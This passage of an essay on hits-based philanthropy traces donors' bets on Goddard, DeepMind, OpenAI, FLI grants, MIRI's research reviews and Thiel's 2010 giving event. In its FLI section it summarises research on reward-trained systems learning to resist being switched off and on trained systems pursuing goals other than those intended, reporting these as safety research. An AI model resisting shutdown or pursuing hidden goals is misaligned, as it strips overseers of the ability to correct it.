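Goddard, a physics professor, launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926, and it rose 41 feet. By then he had published a long engineering study of how rockets could carry instruments into the upper atmosphere, and the Smithsonian Institution had been giving him small grants since 1917. In 1929 the aviator Charles Lindbergh read about him in a magazine, visited him, and persuaded the Guggenheim family to fund him. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space*, the family gave $50,000 at first and some $188,500 in the end.

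Goddard's results could be measured. The first rocket he flew from his new base in New Mexico, in December 1930, reached 2,000 feet and 500 miles an hour. By 1935 the best had climbed more than a mile and exceeded 700 miles an hour. That September Lindbergh and Harry Guggenheim came to watch two launches. Both failed, but the Guggenheim grants continued. Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Researches* cites the historian David Clary, who attributes eight years of renewed grants mainly to Lindbergh's influence with Guggenheim. That influence seems to have mattered more than the rockets' measured performance.

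It is less clear what the Guggenheims' money achieved. Goddard feared that rivals would use his work before he had finished it, so he told hardly anybody about it. When his patrons urged him to preserve a rocket in a museum, he sent one to the Smithsonian on condition that nobody display it without his permission. The engineer Theodore von Kármán later said that no direct line led from Goddard to modern rocketry, and that Goddard was "on a branch that died". Philanthropy Roundtable, an organisation for donors, says instead that American rocket builders started from Goddard's work, and points to his 214 patents. In 1960 the American government paid $1 million to his widow and the Guggenheim Foundation for the use of those patents. The payment shows that later rockets used ideas he had patented, but their designers may not have learned them from him.

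Goddard's case should worry anyone who funds secret research. By von Kármán's account, Goddard lost much of his influence because he kept the details of his work to himself, even though he had a working method and measurable progress. The Singularity Institute was also considering secrecy, as its staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that some discoveries might be too dangerous to share.

### What the famous cases leave out

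Survivorship bias hides how often donors who ignored the experts were wrong. Suppose 1,000 donors each back an idea that most specialists dismiss, and ten of the ideas succeed. Specialists dismissed the 990 failures too, but only the ten successes are written up. A donor who reads only those stories cannot tell whether the odds of success were one in a hundred or one in ten.

While looking for a contraceptive, Sanger went to the Soviet Union in 1934 to meet a doctor called Tushnov, whose method is now forgotten. He had injected thirty women with a substance meant to make them immune to sperm, and it apparently worked for long periods in 22 of them. The Soviet authorities then banned further experiments because they wanted the population to grow. A donor in the 1930s might well have chosen Tushnov's idea over progesterone, because his had results in humans and progesterone had been tried only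 on rabbits. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), the medical philanthropist Mary Lasker recalled that one of Pincus's other ideas had come to nothing in 1950, and regretted having had no part in the pill.

Karnofsky replied to this worry in a footnote. He thought his examples did not come from a huge pool, since each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the subject. This answer is reasonable, but to make it convincing, somebody would have to draw up the lists without looking at the outcomes and then see how everyone on them did.

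Even so, the cases undermine the claim that early research has no results to show. Pincus could repeat a published experiment, and Goddard could measure how high a rocket went. The Singularity Institute's supporters could answer that a mathematical theory may take years to yield a theorem. But a mathematician can state an open problem and publish partial results, and the institute was still trying to write down its open problems in late 2013.

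### How DeepMind found its first investor

The best candidate for a success that came from singularity advocacy is DeepMind, the London AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Legg already had ties to the movement. He had studied under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and after his doctorate he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to an event notice posted by estropico (2009).

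DeepMind's founders needed money, and few investors would fund an attempt at AGI. According to *Book Review*, an essay about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), citing a New York Times report, places Hassabis's conversation with Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

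LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, records only that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference. These versions are compatible if the party was part of the same trip, and in all of them Thiel is DeepMind's first important backer. But they all date from years later, when the company was already famous.

Without the Summit, Hassabis might have reached Thiel some other way, since he had been planning his approach for a year, or he might have found another investor. But Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, so a personal introduction probably helped. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, says Thiel liked the company partly because it was contrarian, but by late 2012 had declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Tallinn's investment fund joined later rounds and ended up with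 about 1 percent. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and two years later a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players.

If this was a hit, it came from the conference rather than from research on Friendly AI. The Summit paid for itself by 2010, so donors can mainly claim credit for keeping the institute and its conference going in earlier years. Thiel's $2.25 million was an ordinary investment in a company, and it was several times the institute's total spending for 2010.

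### OpenAI, and whether speed was a success

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among its founders, and Thiel was among those who pledged money. Musk and Altman wanted a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

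Altman was in a position to know, but he was also teasing an opponent. He did not explain how Yudkowsky had affected the decision, and someone could start a laboratory out of fear of Google without having read LessWrong. The evidence for the institute's part in OpenAI is therefore weaker than the evidence for its part in DeepMind, where several accounts describe a specific introduction.

Yudkowsky regards OpenAI's founding as a disaster. Big Think quotes him as saying that was the day he realised that "humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". He had once wanted to hasten AI, but by the time his circle helped to do so, he thought that faster progress without a theory of safety would be fatal. The result might please a donor who gave in 2001 to hasten the singularity, but someone who gave in 2010 to make it safe might feel that their donation had the opposite effect.

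Karnofsky noted that his historical examples showed how large a philanthropist's effect could be, not whether it was good. That matters a great deal here. Suppose again that one grant in ten has an effect worth 100 times its cost, but let h be the probability that this effect is harmful. Then

return per dollar = 10 × (1 − 2h).

If h is 0.25, the return falls from 10 to 5. At 0.5 the average return is zero, and at 0.6 the portfolio does two dollars of damage for every dollar spent. A funder who counts every large effect as a hit would report the same success rate in all three cases.

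One defence of the institute's influence is that somebody was probably going to build advanced AI anyway, and it may have been better for the builders to include people who had spent years around the warnings. Legg was such a person, and DeepMind did take part in safety research. Whether this outweighs an earlier start to the race depends on who would otherwise have led it, which nobody can observe. But defenders who use this argument have to accept that the institute helped speed up the technology it warned about, and weigh that against any credit they claim for DeepMind's achievements.

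Thiel seems to have had doubts of his own. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) finds them in a talk he gave to the Oxford Union, though the blogger calls this framing speculative and somewhat polemical.

### An open competition, 2015

In 2015, the year he helped start OpenAI, Musk also supported AI safety in a much more conventional way. The Future of Life Institute, a charity run mostly by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico that January. Afterwards Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it planned to award about $6 million of that in an open competition.

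Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants. AI specialists read the first-round proposals, the better applicants submitted fuller ones, and a panel met in late June to choose among them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff followed the process closely, decided that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals, and added $1,186,000. In all, 37 teams shared about $7.1 million. The funded work included research at Berkeley and Oxford on how machines could learn people's preferences from their behaviour, a project on AI systems that explain their decisions, and another on human control of weapons. MIRI competed against university departments and also won a grant, for research led by Benja Fallenstein.

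Research prompted by a rich man's worry about AI could still go through the usual scientific checks. Musk set the subject and the budget, but people who knew the field compared the proposals, and grantees had to report every year. Even a donor who thought the subject was nonsense could have checked whether a team did what it had promised.

Before the second round of the competition, the Future of Life Institute gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many excellent proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer excellent ones. It blamed the institute's conflicting roles, since the institute was asking for money while also supplying the information that the funding decision depended on. Organisers had also told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams withdrew, and deep learning, the method behind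 most of the field's recent progress, was under-represented among the winners.

Social ties between the funder and applicants also remained. MIRI's director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, then Open Philanthropy's parent organisation, and several other applicants were friends or former colleagues of its staff. Open Philanthropy published these connections, so readers could allow for them.

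The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* listed 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. In one paper, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind described how to train a system by reward without teaching it to resist being switched off. Ordinarily, a system that earns rewards by working may learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its rewards. Their method keeps interruptions from affecting what the system learns. Other researchers could examine this result without first deciding whether superhuman AI was near.

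The paper count is weak evidence of how much the research helped. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), the staff judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others promising enough that they might have funded them directly. They probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried that some researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety to get the money, a risk that grows once a subject attracts funders.

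Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own contribution had changed. About eight projects had been below the cut-off before it offered the extra money. After a year, two staff members judged that six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Their judgement was not independent, because one of them, Daniel Dewey, had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. Still, the Singularity Institute's donors had never had a count of projects that included the disappointing ones.

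Nobody could say in 2017 whether the grants had made future AI any safer, and Open Philanthropy had warned from the start that the research might be useless. The competition could show that competent people had done the work and that other specialists could use it. MIRI's share of the work included a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2016, Open Philanthropy also asked outside specialists to judge MIRI's research directly.

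## MIRI's research under review, in secret and at an end, 2013–2026

The research Open Philanthropy sent to specialists in 2016 came from a programme about three years old. When the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, it turned from conferences, essays and rationality training to mathematics. Muehlhauser gave several reasons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting held the previous autumn. He said that other groups had taken over the training and the study of strategy, and that nobody else seemed likely to do the technical work. He also said that mathematics attracted cleverer people and interested universities more.

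Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to solve the problem because civilisation didn't seem to be solving it. He had never had much hope of giving an AGI project that was "about to destroy the world" results that would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning.

Two machine learning researchers at the meeting had doubts. Jacob Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the right skills, and thought developers could add safety later with more technical work. Dario Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build within ten or twenty years, which would learn from examples in a way nobody could inspect. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include such a part in a Friendly AI if it only recognised things and did not choose actions, though he wasn't sure how much anyone could do with it. He worried more about systems that choose actions by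 trial and error. A plan that works 10,000 times in simulation can still fail in the real world, because the two differ. Companies later built their most capable systems almost entirely from learned parts, including the parts that choose actions.

### Agent foundations

In 2014 MIRI published an agenda for what it called agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoning agent should behave. The usual model treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sees a screen, presses buttons and stays outside the game's world. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that this creates difficulties, because such an agent has no sharp boundary, is smaller than the environment it must understand, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against one another.

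*MIRI posts its technical research agenda* summarises the agenda's premise that theory done now would make it easier to design safe systems later. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director, said that the solutions would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe AGI. MIRI wanted what he called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anybody understood Newton's mechanics.

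MIRI's best-known result of this kind is logical induction. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so any mathematical statement it can prove has a probability of 1. Real reasoners don't have time to work out all of those consequences. For example, the statement that some extremely distant decimal digit of pi is 7 is already true or false, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a probability of 10 percent. MIRI wanted a general rule for choosing such probabilities and improving them as the reasoner learns more.

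The rule works like a betting market. Each statement has a contract that pays $1 if somebody proves the statement, and the price of the contract is its probability. The traders are computer programs. Suppose the market offers 20 cents for every contract of the form "this digit of pi is 7". A simple program can sell a thousand of them for $200 and expect to pay out on about a hundred, so

expected profit = 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.10) = $100.

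By repeating the trick, the program could make unlimited money. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It simulates the traders, limits how much each can lose, and chooses prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. The price of the pi contracts therefore settles at 10 cents unless some fast program finds a pattern in the digits. The market also stops pricing two contradictory statements as both likely, often long before anyone proves which is true, because a trader could otherwise profit by selling both.

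The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the procedure is much too slow to be practical. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using it and were not supposed to. He was pleased that his group could now write down a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, which it could not do a few years earlier. Mathematicians could check the proof without an opinion about superhuman AI, but its value to AI safety was much harder to assess.

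### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work from the previous eighteen months. It preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to know what another hire would contribute. The preference also reduced overlap with Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI and was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. MIRI chose four papers and logical induction, which it had not yet written up.

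| Subject of the work | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| How a proof-checking program can reason reliably about programs like itself | One | Impressive work that few computer scientists could have done |
| Estimating the answers to problems too hard to compute | Two | Very mixed |
| Coherent probabilities for unproved statements | Two | Not an important result |
| Learning when the right answers arrive after very long delays | Two | Not an important result |
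| Logical induction | None, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality | Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed a presentation of it |

The outside reviewers came from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) also read each paper. Dewey, who managed the funder's AI grants, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. He and his colleagues then met the advisers for a full day to compare impressions. Sixteen years after the charity's founding, its donors finally had a detailed technical assessment. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three of the papers.

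The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had less potential to reduce the risk than other research it might fund. It was less sure about the agenda's potential, and some advisers thought versions of the approach could be valuable. The amount of work reviewed was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years, and considerably less than a supervised student would have done.

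That comparison covers five selected pieces, not all the work MIRI did with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015. The finding about relevance is more serious. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, which all the leading systems now use, ten years later.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, and that this would be so whether or not it had made real progress. Suppose the chance of a cool reception was 80 percent if the work was good and 90 percent if it was poor. Then

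odds that the work is good after the review = odds before × 0.8 / 0.9.

A donor who began with even odds that the work was good would end at about 47 percent, so the review would hardly matter. But if specialists react in much the same way to good and bad work, donors have no easy way to tell the two apart either. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the difficulty and saw no compelling alternative.

In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. It added that it had made its predictions with low confidence, and that two of the criticised papers had led directly to logical induction. It wrote that if reviewers had missed the papers' importance, either the explanations were weak or the papers alone didn't show that importance.

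### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It was unsure of its verdict because so few people were qualified to judge MIRI's work. It also hoped that MIRI would bring more researchers into the field, that some of them would disagree with the usual approaches, and that a new machine learning agenda would go better.

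Part of the grant was for work MIRI had already done. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved support for its early account of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match what people want. MIRI had written about the problem in depth by 2001, when few others paid it much attention. The grant also compensated senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

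Open Philanthropy was paying for MIRI's early warnings, but it thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had also put off some of the people best placed to act on them. In its view, this style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI.

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, and said it would probably need a stronger, more easily evaluated case to renew the grant then. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The researcher cared about AI safety, and peers generally regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several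 other grants in the field.

The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the old rate. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left the funder sceptical, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One good review can justify a hits-based grant like this, but the reviewer was anonymous, so other donors could not judge how much weight to give the opinion.

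### Karnofsky changes his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained how he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. In 2012 he had assumed that an important subject would have experts. Since hardly any endorsed MIRI's arguments, he guessed that they had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at such an objection was his own distinction between tools and agents.

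After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he found little sign of these objections. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account, describes researchers who were uninterested in the risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, but who had no concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was much like MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his tool argument. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January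 2015 settled the matter for him.

He had also learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. These methods seemed to make agents easier to build than tools and made it very hard to see how a system reached its decisions. In 2012 he had thought both outcomes unlikely.

Karnofsky concluded that no existing academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He had changed his mind about the danger but not about MIRI's mathematics. The grant page that listed him among the decision-makers still described the funder as "unconvinced of the value of this work". His change of mind is therefore a much stronger defence of donations made for MIRI's warnings than of those made for its mathematical research.

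He also became less strict about feedback loops. After reading more history, he came to think people could sometimes do a lot of good through careful reasoning without regular tests. He still considered such tests powerful and thought effective altruists undervalued them. He wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

The weakness in his new position is that if no outside experts exist, a funder has to rely on the people who have thought longest about the problem, many of whom did so because they already believed in it. Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano had thought about these topics longest of all its advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI, and suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. He may also have been more inclined than the others to favour MIRI's approach from the start.

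### Research that donors could not see

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the numbers inside a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. The finished network works, but it is hard to tell how from the numbers. MIRI hoped to find an equally general method whose results people could understand and direct. Its staff wrote a lot of software to test their ideas, and such work seems easier to check than agent foundations. But in November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them.

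Soares used two analogies to explain the risk. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning, and a similar insight might speed up dangerous AI. Soares did not think anyone could reliably tell the two kinds of discovery apart in advance.

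He had other reasons. Researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they said they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the discussion private. MIRI was also in a hurry and did not want to spend time explaining half-formed ideas. Soares compared its notes to Michael Faraday's journals on electricity and magnetism. Those became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell had turned their ideas into a few equations, though Maxwell had hundreds of pages of Faraday's experiments to read.

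Soares expected MIRI to lose recruits, collaborators and scientific feedback because of the secrecy. He also wrote that it would be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting". These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it could keep its main project secret from its donors, partly because money was less of a problem. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 that a rich donor would leave the institute free to do whatever it thought important.

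Four days after the announcement, MIRI opened its annual appeal. MIRI (2018) reported raising $946,981 from 345 donors, enough to pass its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. MIRI was still publishing some research, and in the appeal it called several recent public results "relatively small" compared with papers due to appear later. One of those papers, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, came out in 2019 and described the danger that a trained system might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

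Donors had much less information about the secret work. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year" and said research had "continued apace". In its December 2019 appeal for $1 million, MIRI (2019) said it remained excited about its research directions and would soon have a research team of twenty. That month it also told readers that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. Donors could count the new staff and read independently audited accounts, but they had to take MIRI's word about its largest research project.

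### "Largely failed"

A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the unpublished project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to new experiments.

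In 2018 Soares wrote that he and his colleagues did not expect the research to end soon. MIRI abandoned its main project after about four years and said so in public, which charities seldom do. It did not blame a shortage of money. It also decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter, preferring to wait until its plans were more solid.

Because the work was secret, other people could learn less from its failure. If outsiders had seen it, they might have been able to tell which of Soares's three explanations was right, or have spotted the trouble sooner. Donors could not check whether MIRI had stopped too late or too early, or easily work out what the project had cost. MIRI spent at least $13 million across 2019 and 2020, but some of that went to work it published. In 2020 this included Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent that has no fixed boundary with its surroundings,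 and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for when none of the hypotheses an agent can consider is true.

MIRI's largest gift arrived after this announcement. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and about $4.4 million from Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. MIRI had no settled plan at the time, so these donors were presumably backing its people and purpose. The anonymous donor required no results and set only one condition, that MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024 and the rest from 2025.

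### From theorems to a public alarm

MIRI began scaling back its technical research in late 2020 and moved into communications and policy in 2023. At the end of 2024, it explained that research on making superhuman AI safe, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend work on the most advanced AI, and it wanted to persuade them and the public of this. In a strategy update earlier that year, MIRI had said that it should drop any belief or strategy that proved wrong. Such an organisation can correct its mistakes quickly, but donors cannot hold it to any plan for long.

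The new work is much easier to see, and any donor can read it and judge whether it is good. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's policy researchers wrote a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and studies of how governments could monitor the computer chips it would need.

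It is harder to find out whether they change anything. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. It also planned to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. That would give MIRI the kind of feedback loop Karnofsky wanted in 2012, although outreach was already its largest expense.

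MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show how quickly its spending changed.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.47 million | $2.09 million |
| Total spending | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |
| Income, including investment gains | $2.07 million | $4.58 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.24 million | $12.37 million |

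Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309. The research figure probably includes most of the policy work, since MIRI counts it that way in its 2026 budget, which would leave even less for mathematics. Yet the notes to the accounts still describe MIRI's work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593, but MIRI said producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

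Total spending was somewhat higher than the $7.1 million MIRI had estimated in its December 2025 appeal. MIRI had also underestimated its 2024 spending, projecting $5.6 million. These errors are modest, and anyone can find them. Donors can now check MIRI's finances far more easily than its effect on the world, because its *Transparency and Financials* lists an independent accountant's review or audit for every year since 2012.

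### Donors ask about the record

A reader commented that MIRI's late 2024 update contained "barely any details" about its work that year, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A staff member agreed that the post was light on details. Much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a bigger office and preparing projects to announce later. The staff member thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal the following year.

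In the comments on that appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that it was mainly asking for money from one of two kinds of donors. It wanted to try a variety of unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. It said that past donations had produced its publications on alignment and, more recently, the policy work and the book.

This is the argument for hits-based giving, made by the charity instead of the funder, and it depends on the success rate. People can examine the publications and the book as evidence. The success rate should also include the unpublished research, but donors have little evidence about that except MIRI's own statement that it largely failed.

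The appeal also simplified MIRI's history by describing technical research as the main focus from 2000 to about 2022. In 2013 Muehlhauser had said that the organisation had spent most of its existence on strategy, community-building and rationality training. Its full-time technical programme lasted only about eight years.

The appeal raised $3.4 million, or 57 percent of its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors, more than half of them new, gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, matched the first $1.6 million with money it would otherwise have withheld. About $1.3 million of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December, so the deadline may well have helped.

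Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the appeal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These two gifts made up 79 percent of the $16.3 million raised in the appeal and the weeks after it. Moskovitz's money had reached MIRI before, through his foundation, Good Ventures, which had long worked with Open Philanthropy and funded its grants. Good Ventures lists a grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy had made another of about $7.7 million by May 2021. In all, MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $14.8 million.

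### Thiel turns against MIRI

Peter Thiel, who had provided roughly a third of the institute's contributions in 2010, had probably stopped giving by 2015. MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation as a past donor, with a total of $1,627,000. That total would have placed him third on an earlier version of the list, which ranked people who had given since 2015, but he does not appear near the top.

Thiel's talk at the Oxford Union suggests why. According to the transcript in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends*, he remembered the Singularity Institute as a group that wanted faster progress with a little care. By 2015 it seemed to him to be pushing AI less hard, and had "devolved" into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp". He thought it had gone from transhumanism to opposing technology. As confirmation, he cited an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote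 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should try to die with slightly more dignity.

Thiel went further in a lecture on 15 September 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which relied on recordings obtained by the Washington Post, he said this century's Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

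Thiel's memory of what he funded is only partly right. The institute still hoped to build an AI when he began giving, but Yudkowsky had already given up his own attempt, and in 2011 Thiel praised the work on making AI friendly. He complains that the group came to oppose the technology he wanted, but he doesn't discuss the quality of its research, so his verdict adds little to the specialists' review. MIRI survived the loss of Thiel, its most important early donor, largely by finding richer ones.

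## What became of the eight groups Thiel presented to donors in 2010

It is fairer to judge rich donors by projects they recommended before anyone could know the results than by MIRI or DeepMind, cases chosen with the outcome already known. Peter Thiel drew up a list of such projects for "Breakthrough Philanthropy", an invitation-only evening that his foundation held in San Francisco on 7 December 2010. Eight non-profit organisations each had about five minutes to present their plans to some of the wealthiest people in Silicon Valley.

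In Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, Wade Roush estimated that 200 people came. The Santa Fe Institute, one of the eight groups, put the number at about 300. Thiel's foundation promised to match each guest's gifts made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per group. If 200 guests had each given $1,000 to every group, the foundation would have paid $1.6 million and each group would have received $400,000, including the match. The $400,000 would have been more than 40 percent of the Singularity Institute's income for the year.

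The groups already had many ties to one another and to Thiel. Michael Vassar spoke for the Singularity Institute, and Ben Goertzel, who had rejected the institute's "scary idea" in print weeks before, spoke for the transhumanist association Humanity+. Peter Diamandis spoke for the X Prize Foundation and had co-founded Singularity University with Ray Kurzweil. Thiel had given money to at least three of the eight groups and had pledged $3.5 million for the work of the scientist behind a fourth.

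### Thiel's argument for weird projects

Thiel told his guests that "extensive" technologies copy something that already works, while "intensive" ones make the best existing things dramatically better. He said most philanthropy delivers established solutions to more people. He admitted that all eight agendas might sound "really weird and really strange" to lay people, but argued that anything nobody has done before will seem weird. He thought people who had made their fortunes from disruptive businesses should find disruptive giving appealing too.

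This is a good reason not to reject a project for sounding odd, but it doesn't help a donor choose between odd projects, because useless ideas also sound odd. Even if every breakthrough sounds odd at first, oddness is evidence for a project only if dead ends sound odd less often.

Thiel explained another purpose to the San Francisco Chronicle the day before the event, in an interview reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*. He thought that Americans were pessimistic partly because they no longer expected life to get dramatically better, and that only a technological vision of the future could tell "a powerful and positive story" about creating a better society. A group could help to tell that story without inventing anything. Critics who say that these organisations sell a vision of the future are therefore describing part of what Thiel hoped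 to fund.

Jim Fruchterman, the founder of Benetech, a charity that develops technology for social causes, attended the presentations and wrote about them the next day in Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy*. He arrived sceptical and disliked what he called Kurzweil's "somewhat dystopian" ideas, but the pitches were better than he expected. He found even Singularity University and Humanity+ convincing enough. Only the Singularity Institute's pitch failed completely for him, though he did not explain why.

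Fruchterman accepted Thiel's reasoning that one revolutionary success would justify all the other bets, which is the logic of hits-based giving. He also saw how a project might have indirect benefits. In the 1980s he had worked on a private rocket that blew up, but the experience eventually led him to start social ventures. A venture capitalist told him that evening that you don't have to become a Jesuit to benefit from a Jesuit education, and Fruchterman could imagine talented young people going through Singularity University and inventing useful things whether or not the singularity arrived.

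At least one large gift followed the meeting. Fight Aging!'s *$500,000 for the SENS Foundation from the Breakthrough Philanthropy Meeting* reported that the Arizona businessman Jason Hope had given half a million dollars to SENS, a charity that wants to reverse ageing. The blog's author suspected that the gift owed more to earlier networking than to the event. Hope said he had been interested in SENS "for some time", and Thiel's offer would have matched at most $1,000 of the gift. Another writer, whom Fight Aging! quotes, was surprised by how many guests already had links with at least one of the groups, so Thiel may have been speaking largely to people who already agreed with him.

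### SENS and the repair of ageing

The SENS Foundation took its name from "Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence", a programme devised by the researcher Aubrey de Grey. He argued that ageing is an accumulation of damage in the body, and that medicine should repair the damage before it causes disease. The charity, which later became the SENS Research Foundation, promised to develop these treatments and make them widely available.

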